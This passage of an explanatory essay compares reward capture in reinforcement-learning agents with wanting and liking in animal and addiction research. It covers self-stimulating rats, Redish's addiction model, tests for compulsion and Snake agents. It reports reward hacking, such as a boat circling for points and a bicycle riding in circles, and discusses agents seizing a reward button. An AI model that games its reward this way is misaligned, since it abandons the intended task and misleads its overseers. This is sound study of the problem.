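# Reward capture and the collapse of exploration in reinforcement-trained agents

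## What are wanting and liking, and how does an agent learn from reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. Such agents sometimes fix on one source of reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Instead of finishing the race, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and ramming other boats, yet its score averaged 20 per cent above that of human players.

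Reward capture here means the persistent pursuit of a state that went with reward in training, at the expense of better alternatives. The questions are when it happens, why the learning rules produce it, and whether it ever amounts to compulsion, which is pursuit that continues after the outcome has lost its value or begun to do more harm than good. Animals and people also become fixated on rewards. Neuroscientists who study them distinguish wanting, the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue for it, from liking, the pleasure response when the reward arrives.

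### How an agent learns from reward

At each step the agent is in some state (for the boat, its position and speed and the targets in view), takes an action, and receives a reward that the designers' program computes. Its rule for choosing is the policy, written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

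Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a loop that gives one point per step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 points. A single 50-point bonus for crossing a finishing line cannot match that, however close the line is. CoastRunners did not directly reward progress round the course, and OpenAI found that circling outscored any normal run. The boat's loop was therefore a good strategy under the reward as written. Another agent might circle only because it never found anything better, and someone watching the screen could not tell the two apart.

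The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent expects from there if it follows its policy. The agent has to estimate this, and temporal-difference learning improves the estimate by comparing each guess with the reward and the guess that follow it:

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

δ is the temporal-difference error, or prediction error. After each step the agent adds a fraction of it to V(sₜ). For example, suppose a tone always comes one step before a reward of 10, with no discounting and all values starting at zero. The first reward is unexpected, so δ is 10 when it arrives, and the tone's value rises a little. After many repetitions the tone's value reaches 10 and the reward produces no error. The error now occurs when the tone sounds, because nothing predicted the tone. If the reward then doesn't come, δ is −10.

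Many methods also adjust the policy directly. They raise the probability of actions that do better than the policy's average in that situation and lower the probability of actions that do worse. The difference between an action's result and that average is called the advantage, and the temporal-difference error estimates it at each step.

Reward reinforces whatever behaviour accompanied it, whether or not the trainers intended that behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. The company trained a "nerdy" personality for ChatGPT using a reward signal that favoured answers mentioning goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company audited. Mentions of goblins then became more common in answers outside that personality as well.

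An agent learns about the actions it takes and very little about the others. Exploitation means taking the action that currently looks best; exploration means trying something else to find out what it pays. Policy entropy measures how much room a policy leaves for the second:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s), summed over the actions a

With four actions at probability 0.25 each, H is 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, H is about 0.24 bits, roughly the same as for an even choice among 1.2 actions. (In natural logarithms, which many machine-learning papers use, these values are 1.39 and 0.17.) Under the second policy, the agent has a better than one-in-three chance of visiting a state a hundred times without trying a given 0.01 action. This does no harm if the 0.97 action is the best one. The problem is entropy collapse, in which H falls quickly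 towards zero before the agent has tried the good alternatives.

### The rats that worked for current

Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats will work to receive an electric current in their brains. The discovery was an accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), the psychologist James Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat brief shocks through an implanted electrode when he noticed that it kept returning to the part of the field where it had received the last shock.

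Olds (1958) later reported the rates in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening. After that, the rat pressed it five times an hour or less. With the electrode at one of the best sites, rats learned to press the pedal within a minute or two and then pressed it once or twice a second. The highest rates reached 7,000 presses an hour. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and went back to the same rate.

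Olds considered whether the animals pressed from a compulsion caused by confinement in a small box, rather than to get the current, so he tested rats in a maze. Hungry rats running for current averaged over 100 seconds on the first run of the first day and 12 seconds on the first run of the fourth, before they had received any current that day, which suggests they were heading for a goal. In another apparatus, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful shocks to reach the current than rats deprived of food for 24 hours tolerated to reach a meal. The effect was not this strong at every brain site. A rat with its electrode further forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

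Pressing rates, running speeds and the amount of pain an animal will accept measure wanting, so they don't show whether the rats enjoyed the current.

### Pulling the two apart

For years, researchers generally assumed that wanting and liking went together, and that dopamine produced the enjoyment. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that cells in the midbrain release into the forebrain, and animals given drugs that block it work less for food. The neuroscientist Roy Wise concluded that the drugs abolish pleasure, but later withdrew that view. Testing whether they do requires a measure of liking that does not depend on whether the animal wants anything.

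The taste reactivity test is such a measure. Researchers run a solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so the rat doesn't have to approach or choose it, and count the rat's reactions. Sweet tastes produce rhythmic tongue protrusions and paw licks, while bitter ones produce gapes and headshakes. Human babies make similar faces on the day they are born. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) describes a version in which a rat receives one millilitre of weak sugar solution over a minute while a camera films its mouth from below.

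Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, gave rats a poison that destroys dopamine cells. In some animals it removed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and neostriatum, two forebrain regions central to reward. These rats ate nothing on their own, so the experimenters kept them alive by stomach tube. Their facial reactions to taste stayed normal, with liking reactions to sugar and gapes to bitter quinine.

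Berridge and Robinson tested whether the lesioned rats' facial reactions were only brainstem reflexes, independent of how the forebrain evaluated the taste. They paired a new, pleasant taste with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The lesioned rats learned to react to the taste with disgust, a kind of learning that needs the forebrain. The researchers concluded that dopamine is necessary for wanting rewards but not for liking them.

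Wanting can also increase without liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found earlier that electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat avidly while their faces show, if anything, more disgust at the food. Many of Olds's most effective electrodes were in the hypothalamus, so his rats may have wanted the current without much liking it. The facial test cannot settle this, because a current has no taste. Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness*, describe mutant mice with greatly raised dopamine. These mice seemed to want sugar more than ordinary mice did when they had to run for it, but showed no more liking when they tasted it.

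The argument depends heavily on those facial reactions, and another measure conflicts with them. Rats lick in bursts, which tend to be longer for tastier fluids. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) reviews experiments in which dopamine blockers shortened the bursts much as diluting the sugar does, which suggests that the blockers reduced pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* counters that a rat has to approach the spout and drink voluntarily, so licking reflects wanting as well as liking. This objection is reasonable, but it comes close to ruling out any measure that changes with dopamine.

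Evidence from people is more helpful here because they can report how much they like something. Robinson and Berridge (2024) note in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are apathetic about getting them.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) raises a different objection, that wanting normally follows the value of the reward and diverges from it mostly when something artificially interferes with the dopamine system. The laboratory cases support this, since they involve a poison, an electrode or a mutation. The objection limits how often one should expect the divergence, but it can still occur. Drugs of abuse also interfere with the dopamine system.

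### A disgusting cue that became attractive at once

Wanting can also diverge from what an animal has learned. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained rats to expect a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, Berridge's co-author on dopamine depletion and addiction.) The rats turned away from the lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

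After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the signals of a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the experimenters presented the lever without the salt solution. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the lever the first time it appeared, even though the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They showed no more interest than before in a second lever that signalled sugar or a third that signalled nothing. Once the rats' sodium had recovered, the salt lever lost much of its appeal.

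In the temporal-difference scheme above, the lever's value is a stored number, built up from bad experiences. Only a new prediction error can change that number, and no salt had arrived to produce one. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recomputes how strongly a cue attracts the animal at each encounter, using what the animal has learned and its current bodily state. Most of the rats also made liking faces at the lever that day, so the experiment separates wanting from stored value but not from liking.

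The result is hard to explain with stored values alone, but it is less of a problem for reward learning in general. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) describes a learning agent with a drive term that tracks how far the body is from balance, so the reward from the same salt depends on the body's state. If such an agent also had a model of what the lever leads to, it could revalue the lever immediately. An agent with only stored values would keep avoiding it. It would also keep approaching a lever whose reward had become worthless, which is why tests of compulsion often begin by devaluing the reward.

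### When wanting grows and liking does not

In 1993, Terry Robinson and Berridge applied these findings to addiction in their incentive-sensitization theory. Repeated, intermittent use of an addictive drug makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people over-reactive to the drug and its cues. This change, called sensitization, can last for years after drug use stops. If dopamine drives wanting but not liking, sensitization should make people want the drug more without changing how much they like it.

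One study in Robinson and Berridge's review followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed consistently high. Wanting in this technical sense does not require awareness. In another study, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered salt water and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more, though they told the experimenters that both were placebo and that they were sampling them equally.

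In the most extreme case, again in rats, experimenters stimulated the amygdala, a region that feeds into the dopamine circuit, whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it a mild electric shock. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested that the shocks had become pleasant.

Critics have objected that addicts often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge answer that the theory requires only a widening gap between wanting and liking, and they accept some of the blame for the confusion because a figure in the 1993 paper showed liking in decline. One rival theory holds that people keep taking drugs to escape the distress of withdrawal, but relapse often comes months after withdrawal has passed. Another holds that drug-taking becomes a habit, but habit does not easily explain the ingenuity addicts show in finding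 money and a supplier. These objections do not refute either theory, since withdrawal and habit plainly contribute in many people. Sensitization is also far from universal. Of those who try heroin, 25 to 40 per cent become addicted.

### What dopamine carries

With training, many dopamine neurons stop responding to a reward and respond instead to the cue that predicts it. The error δ shifted in the same way in the example of the tone, and this similarity is the main reason for thinking that dopamine carries a prediction error, a signal that drives learning. Berridge and Robinson interpret the same firing as incentive salience, the pull a cue exerts at that moment.

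Recordings during salt hunger are consistent with both accounts. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the activity of rats' dopamine neurons dropped below its resting level when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than the researchers had previously seen for sugar. This change could reflect wanting, or a prediction error computed on a reward that the body's need has made larger, as in the model with the drive term.

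The lesioned rats that learned to dislike a taste are better evidence against the view that dopamine is only a teaching signal, since they learned with almost no dopamine. But learning to dislike a taste differs from learning which lever to press, and a rat that will not act can hardly show whether it has learned the latter. Robinson and Berridge see a consensus that dopamine's main role in reward is wanting and not liking. Dopamine could still carry prediction errors under that view, and one signal could both update what the animal has stored and make cues attractive in the meantime.

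In a standard artificial agent, the prediction error is used only for learning. It changes the stored values and the policy but does not directly affect the next choice. The policy plays the role of wanting. The reward is a number from the designers' program, and nothing in the agent obviously corresponds to the tongue movements that indicate liking in a rat.

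## What would count as compulsion in an artificial agent?

None of the numbers in an artificial agent is labelled as wanting or liking, so anyone who calls the agent compulsive must first decide which number corresponds to wanting and whether anything corresponds to liking.

### Candidates for wanting

Value, advantage and action probability are all candidates for what counts as wanting in an artificial agent. Suppose an agent at a fork estimates a return of 10 from the left path and 8 from the right, and its policy takes the left path with probability 0.9. The value of the fork is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8, or 9.8. The advantage of going left is 10 − 9.8, or +0.2, and the advantage of going right is 8 − 9.8, or −1.8.

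The neuroscientists McClure, Daw and Montague proposed that a cue attracts an animal in proportion to its learned value, meaning the reward the animal has learned to expect from it. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, objected that learned value changes too slowly to explain the sudden appeal of salt cues to rats short of sodium. Their model adjusts the learned value by a factor κ, which represents the body's current state. Hunger or a sensitized dopamine system raises κ above 1, and fullness lowers it below 1. Multiplying the learned value by a κ of 2 doubles the cue's pull. Multiplying cannot make a disgusting cue attractive, so for salt the model adds the logarithm of κ instead. In both versions, an animal can want a reward more than it expects the reward to be worth, and Zhang and colleagues think this happens in addiction.

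A standard artificial agent has no κ, but it may still pursue something more strongly than its own value estimates justify. Action probability is the best measure of how strongly it pursues something. Value belongs to a state, so it does not favour either path at the fork. Advantage does favour one, but most algorithms that adjust a policy directly use it only in training. Action probability determines what the agent does, much as pressing rates record what a rat does. Pursuit and estimated value can differ in an actor-critic agent, where one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates value, but not in an agent that always takes the action it values most.

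### Why the reward number is a poor candidate for liking

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, suggested that incoming reward might trigger liking when it becomes conscious, while the agent's inclinations to act trigger wanting. The second half of this mapping is close to the one above. The first half has a problem because a rat's reaction to sugar happens inside the rat, while in most artificial systems the reward goes to the training program, which uses it to change the weights (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour). The network's input contains the game screen or the text, but usually not the score. Once training ends, developers can stop computing reward and the agent will act as it did before.

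Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, raise another difficulty. They are content to call reward pleasure, but they deny that it measures happiness, because a designer can add a constant to every reward without changing the problem. Suppose an agent receives −5 at every step of an endless task, and the designer adds 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value of every state rises by 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000, and no action gains on any other. The agent now receives +5 a step and has no reason to do anything differently. If the reward number were liking, this edit would turn constant displeasure into constant pleasure and leave no trace in the agent's choices. (In a task that the agent can end, the constant does matter, because a positive sum per step makes it worth staying.)

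Daswani and Leike propose the temporal-difference error as the measure of happiness. Under this definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero, which they compare to lottery winners returning to their usual mood. They tested the definition on data from 18,420 people who reported their happiness while gambling on a smartphone. Its correlation with the reports averaged 0.56, compared with 0.59 for a running total of reward, and they call the result inconclusive. Even if the error measures happiness well, it does not work as a measure of liking, because a fully predicted reward produces no error, yet long-term drinkers still report liking alcohol.

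*Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024), drawing on work by Holton and Berridge, offers a third mapping that assigns liking to the critic and wanting to the actor. This at least puts both inside the agent and lets them diverge. But a critic estimates all future reward before any of it arrives, whereas the taste test measures a response to what is in the mouth now.

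### What a trained agent pursues

If the agent never sees the reward number, it may not be pursuing reward. An influential argument in AI safety holds that reward is not, in general, the optimization target of a trained agent. The argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts litter in a bin. Early in training, the network has some circuits that detect litter and others that move the gripper, and each press strengthens them. Nothing in the network represents the button yet, so the presses cannot strengthen a plan to obtain more presses. The robot may later learn to model the button accurately, but by then it chooses plans based on what they do with litter, and a plan to seize the button does badly because it leaves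 the litter where it was.

Theorems proving that certain agents converge on the policy with the highest reward assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If people explored this way, everyone would end up taking cocaine, because its high reward would gradually raise the value of every choice that leads to it. But people who never try the drug do not become addicted to it, even if they have read about it. Training does select for high reward, but if every rewarded object in training was red, it selected just as strongly for reaching red objects.

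Critics reply that this shows only that an agent *need not* pursue reward. When reward and task diverge during training, a policy that aims at reward collects more reward than one that aims at the task, so the updates favour the first. A robot that bumps into the button while exploring is rewarded for doing so. In the earliest episodes the finished task, the reward and incidental features such as the button's click all occur together, and the agent may learn to want any or several of them. What it learns to want depends on what it happened to try and what its network could already represent. Language models are a hard case for the original argument because they have read about rewards and grading before reinforcement starts.

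The reply seems right, and it makes the dispute empirical. An experimenter can let an agent choose between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward. Reward capture does not depend on which it chooses, because an agent fixated on the click of the button, which is neither the reward nor the task, is also captured.

### Liking as an early estimate

In *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, Dayan (2022) proposes a function for liking that an artificial agent could also need. An animal eats for nutrition, but the gut's signal of how nutritious a meal was arrives so late that it is hard to tell which action to credit. Taste provides an immediate guess. Dayan treats this guess as a form of potential-based shaping, a technique that Ng and colleagues devised for giving agents hints during training.

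Hints are risky because an agent can exploit them. Dayan mentions a well-known simulated bicycle that received a bonus for riding towards its goal and learned to ride in small circles. Potential-based shaping prevents this by fixing the form of the bonus. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), the potential, which guesses how good each state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

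F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1 and the potential Φ is 0, 5 and 8 at three places A, B and C. Moving from A to B gives a reward of 5, moving from B to C gives 3, and returning from C to A gives −8. A full circuit therefore gives a total of zero, because each potential is added once and subtracted once. If the designer had rewarded the first two moves without penalizing the return, every circuit would have given a reward of 8.

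When γ is below 1, the intermediate terms cancel in the discounted sum, so the bonuses from T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the last one. As T grows, the first term approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. The bonuses therefore cannot make circling worthwhile or change which policy is best, and only speed up learning.

Dayan simulated three flavours to show the effect: one nourishing but not sweet, one very sweet but with no food value, and one moderately sweet with food value to match. The learned value of the nourishing, unsweetened flavour rose slowly to the highest level. The value of the very sweet flavour rose quickly, then fell back to zero. The matched flavour quickly reached its correct value and stayed there. Dayan compares liking to a loan because it increases wanting in advance, and wanting is then adjusted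 once the flavour's true worth is known.

As far as Dayan knows, nobody has run this experiment on animals, and the evidence from related experiments is mixed. Sugar and a calorie-free sweetener trigger the same amount of dopamine release in the ventral striatum, as the theory predicts. But when animals discover that a new flavour is nourishing, their liking changes far less than their wanting, so liking is a less editable draft than the paper's title suggests.

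For an artificial agent, a shaping bonus resembles liking more than the reward number does, because it is immediate, depends on what the agent has just encountered, and is separate from long-run worth. But the bonus still goes to the training program, and many agents have none. The guarantee also concerns only where learning ends up if the agent keeps sampling. Dayan points out that an animal that has wrongly learned to dislike a food may stop eating it before finding out that it is harmless. An agent that stops exploring early can likewise be left with a mistaken first estimate.

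### Agents that learn faster and are less "happy"

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked what happens when an agent's reward depends on its expectations and on comparison with a standard. They gave their agents the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the ordinary reward, Q is the agent's current estimate for the action it took, and ρ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each term counts. The agents had to find food on a 7-by-7 grid with walls, and each step on the food square gave a reward of 1.

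Over 2,500 steps, the best agent that used only the comparison term collected about 2,097 units of food, and the best standard agent collected 1,322. A corridor of four squares shows why. With an aspiration level of 0.95, every empty square gives −0.95, so the squares the agent has visited soon look worse than the unvisited ones, whose estimates are still zero, and the agent moves on until it finds the food. A standard agent receives nothing on empty squares and wanders among them at random. Subtracting the aspiration level, ρ, from every reward is the same as adding a constant. Daswani and Leike say this makes no difference, which is true of the best policy in an endless task, but it can greatly affect how soon the agent finds that policy.

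The extra terms also helped agents leave a place that no longer had food. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, the standard agent collected 840 units over its lifetime of 5,000 steps, while an agent with both the expectation and comparison terms collected 2,846. In the corridor, the standard agent's estimate for the food square approaches 100, and each visit after the food has gone lowers it only a little. With both extra terms, the estimate settles near 1 and collapses almost as soon as the food has gone.

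Dubey and colleagues call the number f the agent's happiness, and by this measure the successful agents were less happy, especially early on. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would receive 0.1 on every empty square and would probably never find the food. Setting the level too high also did harm. On a larger grid, where eating sent the agent back to the start, one agent came to avoid the food because it had learned such low values for the starting squares. "Happiness" is only a label here, and the researchers concede that their definition is simplistic. Other ways of encouraging exploration, such as starting with high estimates, might have closed much of the gap. Still, the results show that the signal driving an agent's learning can move in the opposite direction from what the agent achieves.

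### Four tests

A definition of compulsion needs to specify observations that could count against it. Four tests, all with precedents in animal research, work for both simulated agents and language models.

The devaluation test makes an outcome worthless and checks whether the agent still works for it. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a version in which a rat learns to act for food, eats its fill, and can then act again with no food on offer. Withholding the food keeps the rat from learning anything new during the test. A goal-directed rat stops, while a habitual one carries on. An artificial agent with only stored values is bound to fail if its weights are frozen and nothing in its input signals the change, but it would be odd to call every such agent compulsive. Passing can also mislead, because some agents store which states tend to follow others separately from the rewards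 of those states. These agents adapt at once when a reward changes but not when the route to it does, so a careful tester changes both.

To judge whether persistence despite a penalty is compulsive, we need to know the break-even point. Suppose a loop is worth 100 units of reward to the agent and the best alternative is worth 50. An agent that stays in the loop despite a penalty of 40 still gets more reward than it would by leaving. If it stays despite a penalty of 60, and has had the chance to learn about the penalty, something other than total reward is driving its behavior. Nobody knows the break-even point for Olds's rats on the electrified grid.

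The third test is whether the agent consistently neglects options that it rates higher than the ones it chooses. The experimenter compares the agent's choices with its own estimates, taken from its critic or, for a language model, from its judgements of the alternatives. This test comes closest to what Zhang and colleagues describe, which is wanting something beyond its expected worth. An occasional lapse proves little, because most policies choose partly at random.

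The fourth test presents a cue without the reward and measures whether the agent approaches it. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* gives the example of people who crave popcorn as soon as they enter a cinema but never think of it at a car dealership. Because they have learned to eat popcorn at the cinema, the setting alone triggers the desire. A cue in a policy's input can likewise make an action more likely. Approaching a cue that still predicts reward is sensible, so approach counts as a sign of compulsion only after the agent has had ample opportunity to learn that the cue no longer predicts it.

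All four need a baseline. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recommend using an identical copy of the agent that has not gone through the history suspected of causing the compulsion, a closer comparison than any experiment on people allows. They also warn that a language model, unlike a rat that keeps pressing a lever, has been trained on countless descriptions of addicts and may simply be imitating them.

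### How such signatures are measured in people

*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured wanting and liking separately. Participants repeatedly decided whether to make an effort, adjusted to their own ability, to earn time on TikTok. The researchers measured wanting by estimating from these choices each person's tendency to accept offers regardless of the effort or reward. They measured liking by asking participants how much they were enjoying themselves.

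The first experiment compared TikTok with Netflix in 95 people. They wanted both about equally but liked TikTok less, so the gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok. The theory of addiction as sensitized wanting also predicts a larger gap, but one caused by stronger wanting.

The second experiment included 122 people who said they were addicted to TikTok and 113 who did not. To devalue the reward, the researchers turned the videos grey and removed the sound. Participants liked this version much less but wanted it almost as much. It is doubtful that this counts as a failed devaluation test, because the people who called themselves addicted were no less sensitive to the change than the others, and if anything slightly more so. None of the three signatures (raised wanting, a gap between wanting and liking, and insensitivity to devaluation) tracked scores on a standard questionnaire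 about social media addiction.

Gunschera and colleagues conclude that heavy TikTok use does not work like an established addiction. Their evidence is persuasive on raised wanting but weaker on devaluation. Their measure of wanting is meant to be independent of costs and benefits, so it might not change much when a benefit shrinks. They also did not test reactions to cues. The experiments show why studies of artificial agents should measure wanting and liking separately, check that the devaluation worked, and include a comparison group.

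### Compulsion, a flawed reward and a failure to explore

The circling boat in CoastRunners scored well under a flawed reward, and a simpler case shows how to tell this from compulsion. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for each item it drops into a bin and loses nothing when it empties the bin on the floor. It fills the bin, tips it out and fills it again. No other policy would earn more, and the robot chooses the actions it estimates to be best. The fault is in the reward, so the robot will stop if the designers start subtracting a point for each item tipped out and it can learn about the penalty.

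Other agents repeat an action because they haven't learned that another is better. Suppose a left lever gives a reward of 1 and a right lever gives 10. An agent starts with an estimate of zero for both, always pulls the lever with the higher estimate, and happens to pull the left one first. The left lever's estimate rises above zero, so the agent never pulls the right one. It misses 9 points per pull, even though it is choosing well by its own estimates. Forcing it to pull the right lever a few times is enough to change its behaviour.

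Suppose an actor-critic agent has pulled both levers many times, and its critic correctly estimates the left lever's value at 1 and the right lever's at 10. Its actor still pulls the left lever 95 times in 100. The experimenter then deducts 2 points for each left pull. The critic's estimate for the left lever falls to −1, but the actor pulls it just as often. The agent has enough information, and the reward favours the other lever, so its behaviour fits the definition of compulsion.

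Even then, the experimenter has to keep training the agent, because an actor that learns more slowly than its critic will show the same pattern for a time, just as Dubey and colleagues' standard agent lingered on a square after the food had gone. The left pulls need an explanation beyond slow learning only if they continue after further training with the right lever still available.

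## Can a simulated agent be caught by a rewarding state?

An agent would keep pulling the worse lever, however long it trained, if that lever produced a prediction error that learning could not cancel. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, Redish (2004) proposed that addictive drugs produce such an error in the brain. Redish assumed that bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, even when the user fully expects the dose, so the brain would treat every dose as better than expected.

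### An error that learning cannot cancel

Consider a lever that gives a reward R and ends the trial. Ordinarily the prediction error, R − V, shrinks to zero as the lever's learned value V approaches R. For a drug, Redish's model replaces this error with

δ = max(R − V + D, D)

Here D is the dopamine that the drug adds directly, and the error can never fall below it. (The full equation also includes discounting and the value of whatever state comes next.)

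Redish's simulations set R to 1 and D to 0.025. Suppose the agent adds a tenth of each error to V, which starts at zero. The first dose produces an error of 1.025, so V rises to about 0.1. V reaches 1 by the 36th dose. The value of a natural reward of the same size would level off there, but the drug's error stays at 0.025, so each further dose adds 0.0025 to V. Agents in the model choose each action with probability proportional to its value. The table shows what happens when the alternative to the drug is a natural reward of 2, twice the drug's ordinary reward.

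| Doses so far | Learned value of the drug | Value of the other option | Chance of choosing the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 436 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1,236 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 3,636 | 10 | 2 | 83% |

The lower limit on the error matters more than the extra dopamine. Without the limit, the error would be 1 − V + 0.025, V would settle at 1.025, and the drug would act like a slightly larger reward.

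The limit also keeps the agent from learning about punishment. If every dose came with a loss of 5, the total reward would be −4, but the error would still be 0.025 and V would keep rising. The agent would keep taking the drug far beyond the break-even point, so it is compulsive by that test. It would still be choosing the option it rates highest, but its estimates would be wrong. If the drug stopped arriving, D would be zero and V would fall again.

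In Redish's simulations, agents took less of the drug when it cost more, but the drop was only about half as steep as for a natural reward. The model predicts that this difference grows with use. Redish considered learned value closer to wanting than to liking, and thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain rise without limit. In a variant where each dose weakened dopamine's effect by 1 per cent, all values stayed finite and the agents behaved similarly.

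### What happened when researchers tested the model on rats

An animal that has learned that a tone comes before food learns little about a light that is later added to the tone. Psychologists call this blocking. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error from which the animal could learn about the light. If a drug always produces a prediction error, the animal should learn about the light too, so Redish predicted that blocking would not occur with cocaine.

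Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested the 2004 model's prediction that cocaine would not show blocking, and found that in rats it did. Another of the model's predictions failed in an experiment by Marks and colleagues, which Redish (2021) describes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*. Rats learned that two levers gave the same dose of cocaine, and the experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value because every dose adds some, but the results did not fit this.

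Cocaine may be a poor test because it slows the removal of dopamine and inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine strengthens their bursts, as Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*. They trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine, then let the rats press a lever to turn on the second cue. Among rats trained with food, those for which the first cue already predicted the reward made 59 per cent of their presses on that lever, compared with 69 per cent for the others. This reduction is called blocking. Among rats trained with nicotine, the figures were 57 and 55 per cent.

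Jaffe and colleagues concluded that nicotine is resistant to blocking, although neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue reliably more than chance, so there was hardly any learning to block. The better evidence is that the quarter of the nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue made 74 per cent of their presses for the second cue, against 50 per cent in the lowest quarter. The food rats showed no such difference when split the same way. Redish counts this as a success for the model in the minority of animals that are prone to addiction, which it may be, but the top quarter consisted of only seven rats.

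Keramati and Gutkin (2013), in *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, instead gave the model several levels, from abstract plans down to detailed movements. The drug's bias accumulates from level to level, so the lower levels come to value the drug far more than the higher ones, but all the values eventually plateau and blocking occurs. They also object that earlier models make punishment useless from the first dose, while real animals start to ignore harmful consequences only after long use.

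Many animals that work hard for a drug are not captured by it. In experiments that Redish reviews, rats would press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats both levers at once, they reliably chose saccharin. Only some rats still chose cocaine, and they would also endure an electric shock to get it. So a high pressing rate, like that of Olds's rats, does not show that an animal would reject something better.

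*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a review of research on people and animals, notes that the prediction error for rewards that arrive by chance never stays at zero. This suggests that such rewards might work somewhat like Redish's drug, but the comparison is limited because the errors can cancel on average. If a lever gives a reward of 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, the errors settle at +1 and −1, and the lever's value stays near 1.

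Manu (2025), in *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, criticizes models like Redish's for leaving out craving, recovery, and the planning involved in much drug use. These are serious omissions in a theory of human addiction, but they matter less to whether a learning rule can trap an agent. Redish's equation shows that one can, though the unlimited version is probably wrong about cocaine in most rats.

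### A drug in the game of Snake

Nothing in a standard artificial agent corresponds to D. The training program computes the prediction error from the reward, so if a designer makes an object more rewarding, the object's value rises to match and the error disappears. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) nevertheless aims to extend Redish's model to an agent that plays Snake.

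In this game a constantly moving snake eats seeds on a grid and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The grid was 8 by 8 and the snake started four cells long. Behzadan and colleagues placed a "drug" fruit on the board alongside the seed. A seed gave a reward of 20 and lengthened the snake by one cell, while the drug gave k times that reward and lengthened it by u cells. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for every action in every state, with a discount factor of 0.9.

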